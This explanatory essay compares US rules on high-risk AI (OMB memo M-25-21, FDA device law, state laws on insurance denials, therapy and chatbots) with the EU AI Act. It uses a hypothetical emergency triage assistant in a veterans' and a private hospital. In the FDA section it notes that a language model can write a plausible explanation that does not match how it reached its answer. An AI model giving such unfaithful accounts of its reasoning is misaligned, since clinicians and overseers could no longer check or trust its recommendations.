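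The federal rules closest to the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only to government agencies. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI can meet this definition even if a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules by having someone approve each output.

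Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt a set of minimum practices for such systems. They must:

- test the system before use in a way that reflects its likely results in the real world;
- assess its expected benefits and risks in writing;
- monitor it for as long as they use it;
- train the people who operate it, and arrange human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give people harmed by a decision a chance to appeal where appropriate.

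An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the system. If the agency can't inspect a vendor's model, it can meet the testing requirement by running its own cases through the model and examining the answers.

These practices already apply, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties. But the memorandum sets no acceptable error rate, and each agency judges its own compliance. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. A future administration could withdraw the memorandum as easily as this one replaced the earlier memorandum.

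### The FDA and clinical software

A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from FDA regulation. One condition is that health professionals can check the reasons for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. Interpretability, the problem on which Stanovsky and colleagues base their argument, therefore affects whether the FDA regulates the software. Software that applies a published checklist can qualify for the exemption, but an opaque model usually can't.

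The triage assistant would probably count as a medical device. FDA guidance treats urgent decisions as a reason for regulation, because a professional may have no time to examine the basis for a recommendation. Printing the assistant's reasons next to each suggestion should not be enough to exempt it, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance for software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but this would not give the professional more time to review the recommendation.

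The provider would then have to show that the assistant is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, or apply for authorisation as a new type of low- or moderate-risk device. IDx-DR, an autonomous eye test, took the second route. The FDA has no general rule that a person must approve each output. It considers the manufacturer's intended use and whether the evidence supports that use, which is how IDx-DR could reach patients in 2018.

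The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes in advance. The provider might get permission to retrain the assistant each year if every new version passes a specified test on fresh patient notes. This avoids the incentive in the AI Act's transition rules to keep an old model on sale. It also makes the quality of the test more important, because no official will review each later version.

### State laws that require a human decision

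Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has prohibited health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's records. Software may still approve care by itself.

This one-sided rule saves a lot of work. If an insurer receives 10,000 requests a month and its software would approve 9,000 of them, a doctor who spends five minutes on each of the other 1,000 needs 83 hours a month. Reviewing every request would take 833 hours. The doctor reviews only the decisions that could deprive a patient of treatment, although some wrong approvals will cost the insurer money.

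SB 1120 doesn't set a minimum time per case, so a doctor could still reject a claim in a second or two, as the Cigna doctors reportedly did. It also generally doesn't cover plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law exempts them from state insurance rules. These plans cover most Americans who have insurance through a private employer. Federal rules separately require a suitable professional to review denials based on medical necessity in Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older people.

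Illinois has gone further with therapy. Since August 2025, only licensed professionals may provide it, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients in their place. AI may help with appointments and notes, and it may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to the two-tier proposal's ban on autonomous AI, and it shares that ban's weakness. A company could not earn an exemption even with excellent results from a randomised trial. The ban also depends on what counts as therapy. A general chatbot that comforts a lonely user may fall outside it, while a product carefully designed with psychologists and sold as therapy would not.

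Colorado's general AI law, the Colorado AI Act of 2024, would have required companies to assess high-risk systems for discrimination and, where feasible, offer human review of adverse decisions. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law still requires notices to the people affected and a chance for human review, but drops the impact assessments.

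California's privacy regulator has a more useful definition of human involvement. From January 2027, its rules will require a business to give people notice and other rights when it uses technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in important decisions. To avoid those duties, the business must have a person who can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. But the definition doesn't require evidence that the person catches errors.

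The federal government is trying to limit state laws like these. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so most of these laws will stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

### Disclosure laws for chatbots

State chatbot laws are the nearest American equivalent to the proposal's lower tier. Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot that customers might mistake for a person. New York requires companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one.

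California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders for users known to be minors, including reminders to take a break. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and must warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. Users can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them.

Most of these notices disclose that the product is an AI but don't explain how it may fail. A teenager who knows that a companion is a machine may still follow its advice, just as readers in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues believed the AI label and were persuaded anyway. The suicide procedures are more promising because they require the product to respond differently when someone is in danger.

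None of these laws would require the e-mail provider to warn users about wrong dates. Federal consumer law forbids deceptive advertising, so the provider couldn't claim that its summaries never miss an appointment, but if it makes no such claim, it doesn't have to mention errors.

### The triage assistant in two hospitals

The FDA's rules would follow the assistant into any American hospital. The hospital's own duties depend on who runs it.

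#### A veterans' hospital

The Department of Veterans Affairs would have to treat the assistant as high-impact under M-25-21, because its suggestions affect how quickly patients get emergency care. The department couldn't rely on the provider's published score of 92% if the score didn't reflect likely results in its own hospitals. Even the better evidence, 83% on 500 real notes, comes from hospitals with different patients. The lack of infants in the test matters much less for veterans' hospitals, which see hardly any. But they see many older patients with several illnesses, and the provider's sample may include too few of those.

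The department should therefore draw a new random sample from its own notes. It would also have to write the impact assessment, train the nurses, arrange oversight and keep monitoring. If it skipped any of these steps without a waiver, it would have to stop using the assistant.

These duties work only if the department carries them out. In January 2026 the department's inspector general warned that its health service had no formal way to track risks to patients from generative AI chat tools. Veterans also can't count on enforcing the memorandum in court. A patient harmed by a triage error would file a claim against the federal government, and if the case went to trial, a judge would hear it without a jury and couldn't award punitive damages.

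#### A private hospital

A private hospital in Texas could buy the same product without doing most of this, because M-25-21 doesn't apply to it. No comparable federal rule requires it to test the assistant on its own patients, measure how many errors its nurses catch or publish the results.

The hospital has some duties. Federal law requires hospitals that take part in Medicare to give anyone who comes to the emergency department a medical screening by qualified staff, and assigning a triage level doesn't meet this requirement. The assistant could therefore decide who waits, but it couldn't send a patient home unexamined. Texas requires the hospital to tell patients that it uses AI in their care, though in an emergency the notice can come later. Texas also requires practitioners who use AI to help with diagnosis to review the records it creates. In California, the hospital would have to add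 a disclaimer if it used generative AI to send patients clinical information that no licensed professional had read.

If the assistant may have contributed to a death, either hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. The patient's family could sue the private hospital for malpractice and the provider for selling a defective product. Fear of such lawsuits is the private hospital's main legal reason to test and monitor, but it is a weak one. In 1991 Russell Localio and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals had filed a malpractice claim. At the error rates in the invented monitoring plan, about 110 patients a year would die or suffer serious injury. If 2% of these cases led to lawsuits, the hospitals would face about two a year.

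The same assistant, with the same error rate, could have a monitoring plan in one hospital and none in another, even though patients in the second are at no less risk.

### Comparison with the two-tier proposal

At least outside the new rules on powerful models, US law treats the use of an AI system as more important than the model inside it, as Stanovsky and colleagues do. But it has no general list of high-risk uses. Lawmakers add uses one at a time, often after a scandal, so California has a rule on insurance denials and Illinois has one on therapy, while many equally serious decisions aren't covered.

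The US is also more willing to let AI act alone. The FDA has authorised autonomous eye screening, several states allow driverless taxis, and Utah has a staged pilot for AI prescriptions. The proposal would ban all three. The records of Waymo's taxis and the IDx-DR eye-screening system support the US position on this point.

For lower-risk products, the proposal asks for more than American law does. It would require warnings about likely failures, which most chatbot laws don't.

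### Comparison with the EU

| Question | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| What is binding? | FDA rules, M-25-21 for federal agencies, and various state laws | Medical-device law and the duties for general-purpose models now; most high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who tests? | The government tests some models if developers agree; manufacturers test medical devices and the FDA reviews them; agencies test their own high-impact systems | Providers, with an outside body checking many medical devices |
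| Must a person decide? | Only for certain uses, and often only in certain states | Not usually, but people must be able to oversee and override high-risk systems, and the GDPR limits automated decisions |
| What happens after a failure? | Reports and recalls for medical devices, lawsuits, and occasional government orders | Incident reports, corrective action, fines and compensation claims |

US and EU rules differ less in practice than they appear to. In December 2026, a company selling the triage assistant would be subject to medical-device law in both the US and the EU, but neither would have a general AI law in force for high-risk uses. A federal hospital in the US would have more AI-specific duties than a hospital in the EU.

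If the EU keeps to its timetable, every EU hospital that uses a high-risk triage system will have to oversee and monitor it from August 2028 at the latest, whether the hospital is public or private. A private American hospital will have no such duty unless Congress, its state or a federal health agency creates one.

The EU's rules for the most powerful models are also more predictable, because evaluation is compulsory. American government testers may have better intelligence on cyberattacks, but a developer can refuse to let them test its models. Officials can then wait, negotiate or use a power designed for something else, as they seem to have done with Anthropic.

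### The case for a lighter approach

In remarks on the September accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). There is a reasonable case for this approach. Companies may share more with testers who can't punish them for a bad result, and an agreement can change as quickly as the models do. The EU wrote its law first and then had to postpone much of it because the standards weren't ready. Stoica's argument that nobody can test every future use in advance also supports rules that respond to what happens after release.

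The light approach also spares harmless products from regulatory burden. A small company with an e-mail summariser doesn't need a lawyer to work out whether a general AI law covers it. Medical products still go to a regulator that has reviewed medical devices for decades. States can also try different rules, so if Utah allows AI prescriptions and Illinois bans AI therapy, researchers could in principle compare what happens to patients.

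These arguments are weaker where nobody collects the results, because states learn little from each other's experiments if each measures something different or nothing at all. Voluntary cooperation also works best with companies that already care about safety or fear bad publicity, and the September accord covers only six companies. Different rules in each state raise costs for the small companies that the approach is meant to help, and a new president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office.

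The lack of such duties in private hospitals is hard to defend on any of these grounds. M-25-21, written by an administration that favours light regulation, already describes what a careful hospital should do. The federal government could extend the memo's provisions on testing and monitoring to private hospitals by making them a condition of Medicare payments, on which nearly all these hospitals depend. Small hospitals would need help with the cost. A shared service could sample notes from many hospitals and have doctors review them, which would also reveal errors too rare for any one hospital to notice.
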